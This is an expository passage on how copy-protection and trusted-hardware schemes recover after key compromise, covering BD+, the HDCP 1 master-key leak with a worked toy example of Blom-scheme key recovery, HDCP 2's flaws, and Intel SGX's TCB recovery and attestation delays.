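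They mainly argued that AACS can only remove players, while a studio sometimes needs to repair them. Under SPDC, each disc carries a program that runs on a simple virtual computer, with 59 basic instructions, inside every player. The program can look for signs of tampering, do part of the decryption, mark the picture so that the studio can trace copies, or install a firmware patch. If attackers break one model, the next film can carry code that treats that model differently, and its honest owners can keep watching. A studio can do this without knowing which individual players the attackers hold.

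The evaluators also considered AACS's tracing weak. An attacker would have to copy four to six films with the same player before AACS LA could identify it, so he could avoid identification by buying a new player from time to time. He could also cut out the marked moments, which would remove only 10 to 30 seconds from a full-length film. The evaluators thought it dangerous to rely on license rules when so many manufacturers had to get everything right, and AACS LA later blamed its player makers for breaking those rules.

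The evaluators conceded that an attacker who extracted a player's keys and could also imitate the player exactly in software would defeat SPDC, but they called this extremely unlikely if makers designed their players carefully. The makers of Blu-ray adopted a version of SPDC, called BD+, as an optional layer on top of AACS. HD DVD did not use it. The first films with BD+ came out in October 2007, and a month later Macrovision, a copy-protection company, bought the technology from Cryptography Research. In March 2008 SlySoft released a version of AnyDVD that removed BD+. Later that year Doom9 members were writing their own copy of the virtual computer, which is more or less the attack the evaluators had thought so unlikely.

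The studios then used BD+ as SPDC was meant to be used. In November 2008 they shipped films with new BD+ code that AnyDVD could not handle, and SlySoft needed until the end of December to catch up. No owner had to replace a player, and the films were protected through the weeks when they sold best. This worked better than AACS LA's first revocation. But studios reused code across many titles, so attackers did not have to start again with every film, as the evaluators had hoped they would. Each new program also had to run correctly on every model of player already sold, and some players could not show the first BD+ films until their owners had installed new firmware.

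## Why could HDCP not recover after its master key leaked?

AACS protects a film only until the player decrypts it. The picture then travels through a cable to the screen, and without further protection, anyone could plug in a recorder instead of a television. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) protects the signal on that cable. Intel designed it, and an Intel subsidiary, Digital Content Protection (DCP), licenses it to device makers and issues their keys. The first version came out in February 2000 for DVI, a connector for computer monitors. Later versions also cover HDMI, the connector on most televisions.

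Before a player sends a protected film, it checks that DCP has licensed the receiving device. It then encrypts the picture so a recorder tapping the cable picks up only noise. Both steps require the two devices to share a secret number, even though they may never have been connected before and cannot get one from DCP. HDCP 1, the original version, generates this number using a scheme very close to one that Rolf Blom published in the early 1980s, in which a single master key determines every device key. In September 2010 somebody posted HDCP's master key on the internet, and DCP had no way to replace it for the devices already sold.

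### How two devices agree on a key

The master key is a matrix, a square table of numbers. Each device has a public vector, a list of numbers that it sends to any device at the other end of the cable. DCP multiplies the public vector by the matrix to get a second list, the device key. The maker builds this key into the device, which never sends it.

A two-by-two matrix is enough to show how this works. The arithmetic is modulo 7, which means that only the remainder after division by 7 counts, so 13 becomes 6. Suppose the secret matrix is

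$$S=\begin{pmatrix}3&5\\5&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and a player has the public vector $A=(1,2)$ and a television $B=(3,1)$. DCP multiplies each row of the matrix by the public vector:

| Device | Public vector | With the first row | With the second row | Device key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | (1, 2) | 3×1 + 5×2 = 13, leaving 6 | 5×1 + 2×2 = 9, leaving 2 | (6, 2) |
| Television | (3, 1) | 3×3 + 5×1 = 14, leaving 0 | 5×3 + 2×1 = 17, leaving 3 | (0, 3) |

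When the owner connects the two, they exchange public vectors, and each multiplies its own device key by the other's public vector. The player calculates 6×3 + 2×1 = 20, which leaves 6. The television calculates 0×1 + 3×2 = 6. Both now have the number 6, and neither has sent it through the cable. Any two devices will agree in this way because the matrix is symmetric (the 5 in the first row matches the 5 in the second), so that

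$$A^{T}SB=B^{T}SA.$$

An eavesdropper sees (1, 2) and (3, 1) but needs a device key or the matrix to calculate the shared number, 6. He could guess it in a system this small, but HDCP's shared numbers are 56 bits long. A device with an invented key would calculate a different number, and the player would detect the mismatch because the television has to send back a value calculated from the shared number.

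HDCP 1 does the same with lists of forty numbers. Each device has a public vector of twenty ones and twenty zeros and a secret key of forty 56-bit numbers. The master key is a 40-by-40 matrix of numbers. Because the vectors contain only ones and zeros, each device just adds up the twenty numbers in its secret key that match the positions of the ones in the other device's vector, which takes very little circuitry.

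### What forty devices give away

Every device key reveals something about the matrix that produced it. Suppose someone takes the player in the example apart and reads its key. He knows that the matrix is symmetric, so it has three unknown entries: $x$ and $y$ in the first row, $y$ and $z$ in the second. The player's key tells him that, modulo 7,

$$x+2y=6,\qquad y+2z=2.$$

These two equations leave seven possible matrices. If he also reads the television's key, he has two more:

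$$3x+y=0,\qquad 3y+z=3.$$

Now only $x=3$, $y=5$ and $z=2$ fit, and these values make up the whole master key. With it he can make a device that DCP never approved. For the public vector (1, 1), the matrix gives the device key (1, 0). If he connects this device to the player, both calculate 1, and the player cannot distinguish the device from a licensed one.

The two devices have to be independent. A device with the public vector (2, 4) would have the key (5, 4), which is twice the player's key modulo 7, so he would learn nothing new from it.

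*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that anyone with the keys from forty independent HDCP devices could calculate the master key in seconds on a desktop computer. Forty devices picked at random are enough about 30% of the time, and fifty are enough 99.9% of the time. An attacker could extract the keys from devices or software, or could become a licensed manufacturer and buy them. DCP charged $16,000 for 10,000 sets of keys, so forty sets cost $64 at that rate.

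Blom knew from the start that users might pool their keys to break his scheme, so he tried to make the number who would have to conspire as large as possible for the amount of data each user stored. Forty might be a safe number in an organisation whose members mostly trust each other, but HDCP put the keys into products that anyone could buy.

DCP also could not have avoided the problem by generating its keys differently. The specification did not disclose how DCP made the keys, but Crosby and colleagues did not need to know, because it did disclose how devices use them. Each device adds up the secret numbers that the other device's public vector selects. So if one public vector is the sum of two others, the number it shares with any third device must be the sum of the numbers those two share with that device. Any way of making keys that satisfies this for all devices is equivalent to multiplying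 by a matrix, and the matrix can always be recovered from enough device keys. The flaw was in the exchange that every device performed, so only new devices, or devices with a new protocol, could be free of it.

Crosby and colleagues considered a smaller repair, in which DCP would sign each public vector and devices would check the signature. This would stop attackers from inventing new public vectors. But someone with the master key could still calculate the device key for any signed vector, and so could listen in on licensed devices or copy them along with their signatures. Crosby and colleagues recommended abandoning HDCP for standard cryptography.

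### Nine years of warning

Others found the weakness in the same year, including Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, who estimated that an experienced person with four ordinary PCs and fifty HDCP displays could recover the master key in two weeks. He withheld the details. McCullagh (2001) reported in *Dutch crypto whiz broke dig-vid scheme* that a lawyer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had told Ferguson he could be sued or prosecuted under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law against getting around copy protection. An Intel spokesman replied that the company had received several claims that HDCP was broken and that none had held up, according to HITB's *HDCP Digital Video Encryption System crypto standard cracked says Niels*.

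Intel and DCP knew of the attack by the end of 2001. Crosby and colleagues thank both companies in their paper for helpful comments and for pointing out Blom's work. Somebody at one of the two companies therefore knew where the scheme came from and could have read about its limits.

Little changed after the paper appeared. The US Federal Communications Commission approved HDCP in 2004. In 2006 Felten could find no sign that the paper had altered Hollywood's plans, and he wrote in Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* that somebody was virtually certain to publish the master key within a few years. DCP revised the specification four times before the leak, once in 2003, twice in 2006 and once in 2009, according to W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2026). The changes in DCP's *HDCP Specification 1.2* include a new format for revocation messages and rules for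 devices that pass a signal on. But the keys kept the same form throughout, and AMD's *Formatting HDCP Keys for HDCP 1.x* (2025) still describes forty secret numbers of 56 bits each.

DCP published a replacement, HDCP 2.0, in October 2008, almost two years before the leak. But the registry lists HDCP 2.0 specifications only in a general form and for a wireless video link, and HDCP 1 remained in use over the cables people already had.

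HDCP's designers told Crosby and colleagues that the scheme had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a chip, but the paper estimates that a secure design would have needed just under 30,000. Felten put the cost of 10,000 gates at $100 at the very most and possibly far less, and a reader with experience of chip design thought even that far too high. Felten concluded in Princeton CITP's *HDCP* that the designers had probably known about the weakness and accepted it, because the encryption was there mainly as "a hook on which to hang lawsuits". The DMCA would apply to anyone who made an unlicensed device, because they would have to get round the encryption, however weak it was.

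Felten admitted that he had no proof of his theory. One reader, an engineer who had worked on several security systems, thought it much more likely that managers had cut the gate budget without understanding what they were giving up. Felten answered that managers who really cared about security would have listened to their engineers. His theory is hard to test, because a company would have sued once the key was out whether it had planned to rely on lawsuits or had made a mistake. But the theory does explain fairly well why nobody hurried to replace the scheme after 2001.

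### What the leak exposed

The master key appeared on Pastebin, a site for sharing text, on 13 September 2010, according to BGR. Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* dates Intel's confirmation to 16 September. TechSpot reported that Intel had generated device keys from the posted numbers and found that they worked with HDCP. Intel did not know who had posted the numbers or how that person had got them. Someone may have calculated the matrix from about forty devices, as the 2001 paper described, or copied it from DCP or whoever generated its keys, but how it leaked made no difference for the devices already sold.

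On the day Intel confirmed the leak, Felten explained in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* that it had defeated both HDCP's encryption and its authentication of devices. Anyone who recorded the two public vectors exchanged at the start of a connection could calculate the device keys and decrypt the film that followed. An unlicensed manufacturer could also make device keys that every licensed player would accept.

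DCP could not restore HDCP 1 by issuing a new matrix alone, because a new master key works only between devices that both have keys made from it. In the small example, suppose DCP switched to a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (2, 3) and made a new television with the public vector (1, 1). The television's device key would be (3, 5). When connected to the old player, the television would calculate 6 and the player would calculate 1, so the connection would fail. DCP would have had to change the keys that manufacturers had built into every player, amplifier and television, all at roughly the same time. AACS LA could at least put a new media key on each new disc, whereas HDCP's updates could only list devices for players to refuse.

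### Why the revocation list could not help

HDCP has had a revocation list since its first version. If someone extracts one television's key, DCP can add that television's public vector to the list and give the list to film distributors, who send it out with their films. Microsoft's *OPM_SET_HDCP_SRM*, a page for Windows programmers, describes how a PC's video output uses the new list to check connected devices. According to Crosby and colleagues, DCP's license provided for revocation when a device key had leaked or when the US National Security Agency asked for it.

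The revocation list is a reasonable answer to one stolen key, but someone with the master key can replace a revoked identity with a new one, as Cablefax's *The High Def Security Crack* pointed out in 2010. Each identity is an arrangement of twenty ones and twenty zeros. There are about 138 billion such arrangements, and the master key can generate a working device key for any of them. DCP would have to find each forged identity, add it to the list and wait for new films to carry the updated list to players. At five bytes per entry, a list of all possible identities would take up nearly 700 gigabytes, and it would revoke every licensed device along with the forgeries.

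A forger could also copy the identity of a real television, because devices send their public vectors to anything that connects to them. If DCP revoked that identity, the television's owner would lose the picture. Crosby and colleagues described an unlicensed device with no fixed identity, which could not be put on a revocation list, but this would work only if DCP made the keys for players and screens from the same matrix.

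### Lawsuits in place of repair

Intel responded mostly with legal enforcement. Its spokesman, Tom Waldrop, told Cablefax that "enforcement is a big part of our strategy". Several hundred companies had signed DCP's license and would go on using HDCP, and Intel could use the DMCA against anyone who sold a device based on the leaked key. Felten also expected the big electronics makers to carry on as before. He thought HDCP had always been less a security system than a way to control which devices reached the market, and the leak did not release companies from their license contracts.

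Intel also relied on the difficulty of building such a device. Waldrop said that nobody could exploit the key in software alone, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. The signal in the cable is uncompressed, and high-definition video can run at up to 2.23 gigabits per second, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). At that rate, a two-hour film would fill about two terabytes. Paul Kocher, chief scientist at Cryptography Research, agreed that the leak would make little difference to piracy at first, but expected somebody to build a capture device within a few years. Fourteen months after the leak, a German research team defeated HDCP with off-the-shelf hardware, as Advanced Television's *Intel's HDCP system cracked by researchers* (2011) reported. Until then, people had thought that an attacker would have to reproduce the HDCP chip.

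The leak was of limited use to pirates at first, because SlySoft and others could already decrypt films on the disc, where they are compressed and much easier to store than the uncompressed video on the cable. Copying from the cable became more useful when studios began to stream films in ultra-high definition (4K). In November 2015, copies of 4K streams from Amazon and Netflix appeared online, and DCP and Warner Bros. soon went to court, according to Engadget's *Intel, Warner sue over device that strips 4K copy protection* (2016).

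Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. sued LegendSky, which they believed to be based in China, over HDFury, a series of small boxes that sit between a player and a screen. Their *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015) alleges that the boxes remove HDCP and output the film unencrypted. It lists fourteen products, three of which the plaintiffs said they had tested. Only one of the fourteen was supposed to work on HDCP 2.2, then the newest version. The others worked on versions of HDCP 1 or on versions that LegendSky had not specified.

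LegendSky replied that its device only converted the signal to an older version of HDCP, which it considered legal, and countersued for defamation. The two sides settled in April 2016, with DCP and Warner Bros. on the "losing" end, according to TorrentFreak's *4k content protection stripper must pay 5 million in damages* (2016). A month later, the two companies reached a much better settlement with Ace Deal, a Californian shop that agreed to pay $5.2 million and stop selling similar boxes, according to Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* (2016).

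Two settlements are limited evidence, but they suggest that a lawsuit, used in place of a technical repair, can take a product off the shelves and deter other shops, provided that the seller is within reach of an American court and has something to lose. The boxes already sold still work, however, and the leaked key remains usable.

### A new protocol beside the old one

HDCP 2 doesn't use Blom's scheme. Each receiving device, such as a television, has its own pair of keys and a certificate signed by DCP, which contains the device's public key and serial number. The player checks the signature and the revocation list. It then chooses a random number, encrypts it with the television's public key and sends it to the television, which alone can decrypt it. HDCP 2 uses standard methods (RSA for the certificates and AES for encryption), as Crosby and colleagues had recommended in 2001.

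Recovery is easier when device keys are not derived from DCP's signing key. An attacker who extracts the private keys of forty televisions gets forty identities, all of which DCP can revoke, and the keys don't help him create another. If the signing key itself leaked, attackers could forge certificates, and DCP would have to replace the public key that players use to check them. An AI chip with a fixed public key would have the same problem. Even with the signing key, though, someone who only recorded the signal between two honest devices could not decrypt it.

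The new protocol also had flaws. In August 2012 the cryptographer Matthew Green published two in version 2.1 in *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1*, a post on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. The first exposed the secret shared by a player and a television, and with it any film an attacker had recorded from the cable. Another researcher, Martin Kaiser, confirmed this flaw on a Samsung television and a Samsung phone. The second let an attacker get around the distance check, which requires a television to answer a challenge within seven milliseconds so that nobody can relay a film to a distant screen over the internet. An engineer at the security firm Discretix had found the second flaw before Green did.

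DCP did not have to replace a master key this time, because none of its secrets had leaked. It changed the protocol and issued version 2.2 within weeks, and Green thought the changes fixed both flaws, "at least in new devices". Devices with earlier versions would stay vulnerable unless their makers could update them and did.

Old equipment was a bigger obstacle than either flaw. Kocher told Cablefax in 2010 that set-top boxes would have to keep supporting the broken protocol as long as people kept their existing televisions, and that an attacker could trick a new box into using it. A reader of Felten's post who worked on HDMI products wrote that cable and satellite companies planned to keep their boxes in use for ten years or more. A player that supports both versions therefore protects a film no better than HDCP 1 does if it accepts HDCP 1 for that film.

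The film studios responded by requiring a newer version of HDCP for their most valuable films, those in 4K. Hardly anybody owned a 4K television when the format arrived, so studios could insist on the new protocol without cutting off many customers. By 2015, according to DCP and Warner Bros., HDCP 2.2 was the only widely adopted protection for 4K video sent to a screen. DTLA, a body that licenses protection for home networks, accepts only version 2.2 or higher for one of the protection levels in its *Approvals for Persistent Storage and Digital Output Reprotection Technology*, which also excludes the flawed early versions of HDCP 2. HDCP 1 was never repaired, and ordinary high-definition films could still go out under it. Some people with older screens did want the 4K films, and LegendSky's website advertised its box as a way to watch HDCP 2.2 films on displays without HDCP 2.2.

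HDCP 1 was still supported many years after its master key leaked. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) still provides for sets of device keys and for revoking them, although it states that neither the license nor the specification specifies how a product should respond when DCP revokes a device. W3C's registry still listed versions 1.0 to 1.4 in June 2026, but this is weak evidence because the registry's rules forbid deleting entries. The AMD guide, for a design that sends video over HDMI 2.1, a recent version of the connector, is better evidence. In August 2025, almost fifteen years after the leak, it still set aside space for HDCP 1 keys.

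## How does Intel SGX regain trust after a security flaw?

HDCP 1 had no way to give new keys to devices that people already owned. Intel built a way to do this into Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which it introduced in its processors in 2015 to keep part of a program secret from the rest of the computer. When someone finds a flaw in SGX, Intel sends out a fix, the processor calculates new keys, and parties relying on SGX can refuse machines that still use the old ones. Intel calls this trusted computing base (TCB) recovery, after its term for everything that has to work correctly for SGX to be secure. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, its count of recoveries reached 21 in February 2026, although the latest concerned only TDX, a newer Intel technology that protects whole virtual machines.

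### What an enclave promises

SGX puts sensitive code and data into an enclave, a part of memory that only the code inside it can read or change. *SGAxe*, a paper about one of the attacks on SGX, says this protection is also meant to cover the enclave's data inside the processor. Someone who controls the operating system, as the owner of a PC does, should see only encrypted data. SGX relies on the processor, on its microcode (the firmware that controls how the processor carries out instructions), and on a few enclaves that Intel wrote. It doesn't rely on the operating system or on the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer.

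A remote company must confirm that it is dealing with a real enclave before it sends anything secret. Suppose a film service wants to send a key to a player program on a customer's PC. As the program's enclave loads, the processor calculates a fingerprint of its code. One of Intel's enclaves puts the fingerprint into a statement and signs it with the machine's attestation key. The film service checks the signature, the fingerprint and the machine's security version, or has Intel check them. If the checks pass, it sends the film key, encrypted so that only that enclave can read it.

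An attacker therefore gains more from the attestation key than from the contents of any one enclave. *SoK* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues), better known as SGX.Fail, explains that someone with this key can pass attestation for an enclave that is really running as an ordinary program. The film service would receive a valid statement and send its key to a program whose owner can read everything in it.

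### New keys from an old secret

Intel cannot change a processor's circuits after sale, but new microcode can get round many faults in them, as Intel's Ittai Anati explained in *TEE* (2016), a talk from before any of the major flaws became public. Recovery takes four steps:

1. Intel writes and signs corrected microcode and raises its security version number.
2. The machine restarts with the new microcode. The processor combines the new number with a secret fused into it at manufacture, and calculates new sealing keys, which encrypt enclave data on disk, and a new provisioning key, which identifies the machine to Intel.
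3. With the provisioning key, the machine proves to Intel's server that it is genuine and has the fix. It then registers a new attestation key.
4. Intel publishes signed data showing which versions are current and which are out of date, and relying parties use this to decide which machines to accept.

The flaw may already have exposed the old keys, so nobody must be able to calculate the new keys from them. SGX uses a one-way function for this, as AACS does. In a simplified version, suppose version numbers can go up to 10 and the processor calculates the key for version 10 directly from the fused secret. It then calculates each lower key from the one above it:

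$$K_{v-1}=H(K_v),$$

where $H$ is the one-way function. Microcode of version 3 receives only $K_3$, from which it can calculate $K_2$ and $K_1$ but not $K_4$. If a flaw exposes $K_3$, Intel issues version 4. The corrected microcode receives $K_4$ and can still calculate $K_3$, which it needs to open files that the enclave saved before the update. Otherwise every security fix would make the customer's stored data unreadable.

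*Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by the moderator Scott_R_Intel on Intel's forum, says that a running processor will not load microcode with a lower security version than it already has. But microcode updates are lost when the machine restarts, so the BIOS has to load them again each time. An owner may therefore be able to return to the flawed version by restarting with an older BIOS. The processor will then calculate only the older keys, so the machine cannot attest to the newer version. The relying party can therefore detect the rollback, although SGX does not fully prevent it.

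All of this depends on the fused secret staying secret. Anyone who obtained it could in principle calculate that processor's keys for every future version, so raising the version number would no longer help. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian security firm Positive Technologies, claimed to have extracted one of the two root keys from an Intel processor after several years of work, and considered the other compromised too. The article's headline described an attack as unlikely.

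Relying parties also depend on the private key at the top of Intel's certificate system. Fortanix, which sells software for enclaves, explains that the authenticity of the list of secure and insecure versions ultimately depends on this key. If the key leaked, an attacker could forge a list that showed outdated machines as current, and relying parties would have to stop accepting the old root certificate.

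### Refusing a single machine

Raising the version number lets relying parties refuse every machine without the fix, including machines that no one has attacked. If an attacker has extracted one machine's key, Intel would rather revoke only that key. SGX has had two forms of attestation, which handle revoking a single key very differently.

The older form, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), uses group signatures. Intel put its processors into groups and gave each processor its own private key, but a single public key verifies signatures from the whole group. To protect owners' privacy, a relying party learns only that some genuine processor in the group signed a statement, not which one. After a firmware fix, the machine moves to a new group, so a relying party can tell from the group which firmware version the machine has. Intel describes the same change of group for its management engine, a separate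 processor that also uses EPID.

The scheme revokes a machine without revealing the identities of the others by requiring every machine to prove, for each entry on the revocation list, that it is not the revoked one. Van Schaik and colleagues calculated that if an attacker extracted and published the keys of about 720,000 machines in one group, each attestation in that group would take about an hour. That is 5 milliseconds per revoked machine, so revoking a few dozen would hardly be noticeable. They estimated that such an attack would cost $36 million, or $50 per machine.

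As with AACS, Intel has to learn which key to revoke. In EPID's most private mode, an observer cannot tell whether two signatures came from the same machine, so a stolen key is hard to identify unless the thief publishes it.

The later form, designed for data centres, gives each processor its own key for certifying the attestation key, along with a certificate signed by Intel. Intel can revoke one processor by adding that processor's certificate to a revocation list, and the other processors don't have to prove anything extra. Relying parties download the certificates and version data and check statements themselves, without sending each one to Intel. They can also tell when two statements come from the same processor, which would be a greater privacy concern for a home user than for a company that owns its servers.

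Revoking a processor's certificate doesn't give the processor a new key. If the certification key comes only from the fused secret and the version number, the processor will presumably calculate the same key until Intel raises the version for everyone. After the memory-bus attacks of 2025, a user posted *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform* on a forum, asking Intel how to recover from a leak of this kind of key.

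### Five flaws since 2018

Researchers have published several dozen attacks on SGX. Many only reveal patterns in how an enclave uses memory, and developers can guard against these by writing the enclave's code differently. The five attacks in the table let attackers obtain secret keys, and developers could not fix them alone. Van Schaik and colleagues cover the first four, discussing SGAxe under CacheOut, the processor flaw it exploits. Daniel Moghimi of Google announced the fifth, Downfall, on 8 August 2023.

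| Flaw | Made public | What it exposed | What Intel replaced | Did the fix reach older processors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | August 2018 | Enclave memory, including attestation keys | Microcode, sealing keys, attestation keys | Yes, back to the 2015 generation |
| Plundervolt | December 2019 | Encryption keys in use inside an enclave | The same, with one power setting disabled | Yes, back to the 2015 generation |
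| SGAxe | June 2020 | Attestation keys | Microcode, sealing keys, attestation keys | Yes, back to the 2015 generation |
| ÆPIC Leak | August 2022 | Enclave memory, including sealing and attestation keys | The same, but months after disclosure | The flaw affected only recent processors |
| Downfall | August 2023 | Sealing keys and other data in use | Microcode, sealing keys, attestation keys | Yes, if Intel still serviced them |

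A "yes" means that Intel made a fix available, though some machines may not have received it. But none of these five flaws required replacing the processor, so on this evidence Intel's design for recovery was sound.

Newer processors were not always safer. Foreshadow affected the generations of 2015 to 2017 and none of the later ones in the study. ÆPIC Leak affected only the two newest generations, both from 2021. Another flaw published in 2022, MMIO Stale Data, affected all eight generations in the study. A new generation of chips therefore does not necessarily force attackers to start over, which some hope it will do for AI hardware.

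Some repairs also took features away from the owner. For several of these flaws, a fully updated machine still receives a warning status if its owner leaves on hyper-threading, which lets one processor core work on two tasks at once. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025), a guide for developers, has recommended turning this feature off since its January 2023 edition. For other flaws, developers also have to correct the enclave's own code, and Intel concedes that its verification data cannot show whether they have.

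Intel stops sending security updates for a processor to the general market on a date it sets for each product, though it may still offer them for a fee. At a later date, it stops assessing the product for flaws. Starting with the next recovery after that, the processor can no longer get a positive attestation result against the newest verification data. A processor can therefore lose its trusted status because Intel has stopped assessing it, even if no one has found a new flaw in it.

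### Who has to pass on the fix?

After Intel writes new microcode, the computer or motherboard manufacturer has to include it in a BIOS update. The manufacturer tests the update separately for each product, because a faulty one can damage the motherboard. The owner then has to find the update, install it by hand and restart. Intel depends on both the manufacturer and the owner, and neither necessarily has much reason to act quickly.

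Intel could not simply use the operating system's automatic updates, because SGX assumes that the operating system may be hostile. Under EPID, microcode loaded by the operating system also arrives too late to change the keys, which the processor calculates before the operating system starts. The new microcode can fix the flaw, but the machine keeps the old version's keys and continues to attest as out of date.

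Microsoft distributed microcode with Windows. Van Schaik and colleagues checked six flaws and found that Microsoft had released fixes for three within a week of disclosure, one after 50 days and two after 83 days. A machine repaired this way could still fail attestation. Intel's support site describes a similar case in *Remote Attestation Reports Security Vulnerabilities even when Latest Microcode is Installed*. In another support page, *Encountered Error*, a user's machine was still out of date after a recovery, and Intel told the user to get the newest BIOS from the computer maker and reset SGX.

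To measure the delay, van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The manufacturers' release notes were inconsistent, so the researchers searched the update files for microcode. They found about 173,000 microcode updates. About 5,300 of these were the first on a particular product to fix one of six SGX flaws that undermined attestation.

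They then counted the days from the public disclosure of each flaw to the release of the BIOS update. Manufacturers' median delays ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo. At the median manufacturer, half of the products got their fix 52 days or more after disclosure. Some products got theirs before disclosure, presumably because Intel had given the manufacturer advance notice.

The study also reports delays of 37 to 329 days for all Intel microcode, including updates unrelated to security, measured from the day any of the manufacturers first shipped the microcode in a BIOS. HP and MSI had the shortest median delay and Lenovo the longest. Manufacturers evidently gave security fixes some priority. But for ordinary software, earlier research cited in the study found that 78.8% of published flaws had a fix ready by the day of disclosure.

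The true delays were probably longer for many owners, because the study included only products that eventually received a fix. It also measured when an update became available, and the researchers couldn't find out how many people installed it. Other problems may cause the study to overstate the delays. Manufacturers sometimes remove old updates from their websites, in which case a later update would look like the first with the fix. The flaw behind SGAxe, one of the six studied, is also an outlier, because Intel took three months to release a fix after first acknowledging it. None of these problems seems large enough to make a delay of days look like one of weeks or months.

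### Updating without a new BIOS

Intel later found a way to bypass the computer maker for some fixes. Previously, a machine could update its attestation only by restarting. Intel (2021) explains that attestation has to reflect the oldest microcode that has run any enclave since the computer started. An enclave that ran on flawed microcode may already have lost its secrets, and installing the fix while the enclave is running doesn't change that.

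With the newer method, the operating system loads the corrected microcode and shuts down every enclave. The processor checks that no enclave memory is still in use, replaces an internal key and raises the version number in its attestations. The enclaves can then start again, and the server does not need to reboot. However, the method works only with certificate-based attestation, and some microcode still has to come from the BIOS.

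Intel's records show both cases for its third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors. These processors needed a new BIOS in the recovery of late 2024 (number 18), but the operating system could load the fix in the recovery of May 2025 (number 19). Intel mistakenly told relying parties to require a BIOS update in May anyway, as Scott_R_Intel acknowledged in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*. Until Intel corrected the error, relying parties that followed the newest data could have rejected properly repaired machines.

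### How long can an outdated machine pass?

An attacker who wants to use a known flaw will leave his own machine unrepaired, so security depends on when relying parties stop accepting the old version. They cannot reasonably do that on the day of disclosure, because most honest owners have had no chance to update. Slow BIOS updates therefore help attackers by giving relying parties a reason to wait.

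Under EPID, Intel's own service checked every statement, so Intel had to choose one grace period for everyone. Intel says some software vendors wanted a longer period, some a shorter one and some none at all. After Intel disclosed the ÆPIC Leak flaw on 9 August 2022, affected machines still received the highest status, "trusted", two months later. Intel planned to complete the recovery by 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure. It brought the dates forward only after van Schaik and colleagues had reported their results, to 29 November 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

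In the meantime, relying parties could not tell which machines had keys that an attacker could extract. During the delay, the researchers connected a vulnerable server to Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy, and extracted a secret shared by all the network's machines. CyberLink also created a risk, because its PowerDVD software accepted machines even after Intel had marked them as out of date.

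With the certificate-based form, each relying party can choose its own grace period by requesting the new verification data on the day of disclosure or waiting. In August 2023, a party that made no choice got the data about six to eight weeks after disclosure, unless Intel had postponed it. Intel has since extended this default delay to 12 months. Scott_R_Intel presented the change as a way to give customers more choice and urged them to make sure they understood its implications.

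Intel began five recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026, or about one every six months. A relying party that keeps the default setting will usually be about two recoveries behind. In March 2026, for example, it would not have required the fixes that Intel disclosed in May and August 2025. Some of these fixes address less serious flaws than Foreshadow, and some apply only to TDX. But if flaws that expose attestation keys appear at least once a year, an attacker will always have one that works against the default setting. AACS LA had the same problem when attackers could break players faster than it could revoke their keys.

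A company that runs its own data centre can update its servers promptly and then require them to run the newest version, but a software firm whose customers use their own PCs depends on millions of people installing a BIOS update.

### Secrets that have already leaked

Recovery protects what a relying party sends to an enclave after the fix, but not what an attacker has already taken. SGX lets corrected microcode calculate the old sealing keys so that owners can open their existing files. An attacker who has extracted one of these keys and copied the files it seals can open them too, however many times Intel raises the version number.

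A new attestation key does not replace the relying party's own secrets. Films already encrypted with a stolen key stay exposed, as old discs did under AACS. New keys also cannot make medical records secret again once an attacker has read them. Van Schaik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use several encryption keys instead of one master key, so that an attacker who breaks into one enclave gets only part of the data.

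## What happens when enforcing an update would cut off legitimate users?

A relying party that refuses outdated devices also turns away honest customers who own them. If it accepts those devices, attackers can keep exploiting a flaw the maker has already fixed. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the developer's dilemma. With SGX, refusing outdated machines would have hurt customers, because BIOS fixes often took weeks or months to arrive and some older machines could never regain full trust.

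### PowerDVD accepted outdated machines

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray (4K) discs on a PC. These discs use AACS 2, a newer version of AACS whose specification the licensing authority has kept secret. Earlier player programs shipped with their device keys inside, but PowerDVD downloads its AACS 2 keys from CyberLink's server, which sends them only to an SGX enclave that has passed attestation. This should have prevented a repeat of the 2007 leaks from player programs, because the keys are never in ordinary memory.

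However, CyberLink's server also accepted machines that Intel had marked as out of date. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation key from a machine with a 2015-generation processor that lacked the fix for Foreshadow, a flaw made public in 2018. The key let them pass off an ordinary program as CyberLink's enclave, and the server sent that program working device keys. They used those keys to play an unmodified disc in VLC, a free video player, on a Linux computer without SGX.

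The download also contained the key to CyberLink's encrypted AACS 2 code, and the researchers used it to write the first public description of the protocol. They thought AACS 2 was well designed and blamed its defeat on its reliance on SGX. But CyberLink had also weakened the secrecy by shipping an unprotected file with nearly the same code, apparently a debugging module left in by mistake.

AACS LA can revoke stolen device keys, but that would not have been enough here. As long as the server accepted outdated machines, an attacker with a working attestation key could have asked it for the new device keys. CyberLink would also have had to refuse the attacker's machine, and unless someone discovered which attestation key he was using, that meant refusing every machine with the same flaw.

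CyberLink had good reason to keep accepting unpatched machines. Its customers wanted to watch films, and many had probably never updated their BIOS. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' website, points out that requiring SGX had already ruled out many PCs. A stricter policy would have cost CyberLink sales, while the studios would have borne most of the loss from copied films. Even after reporting their findings to CyberLink, the researchers expected it to continue accepting these machines.

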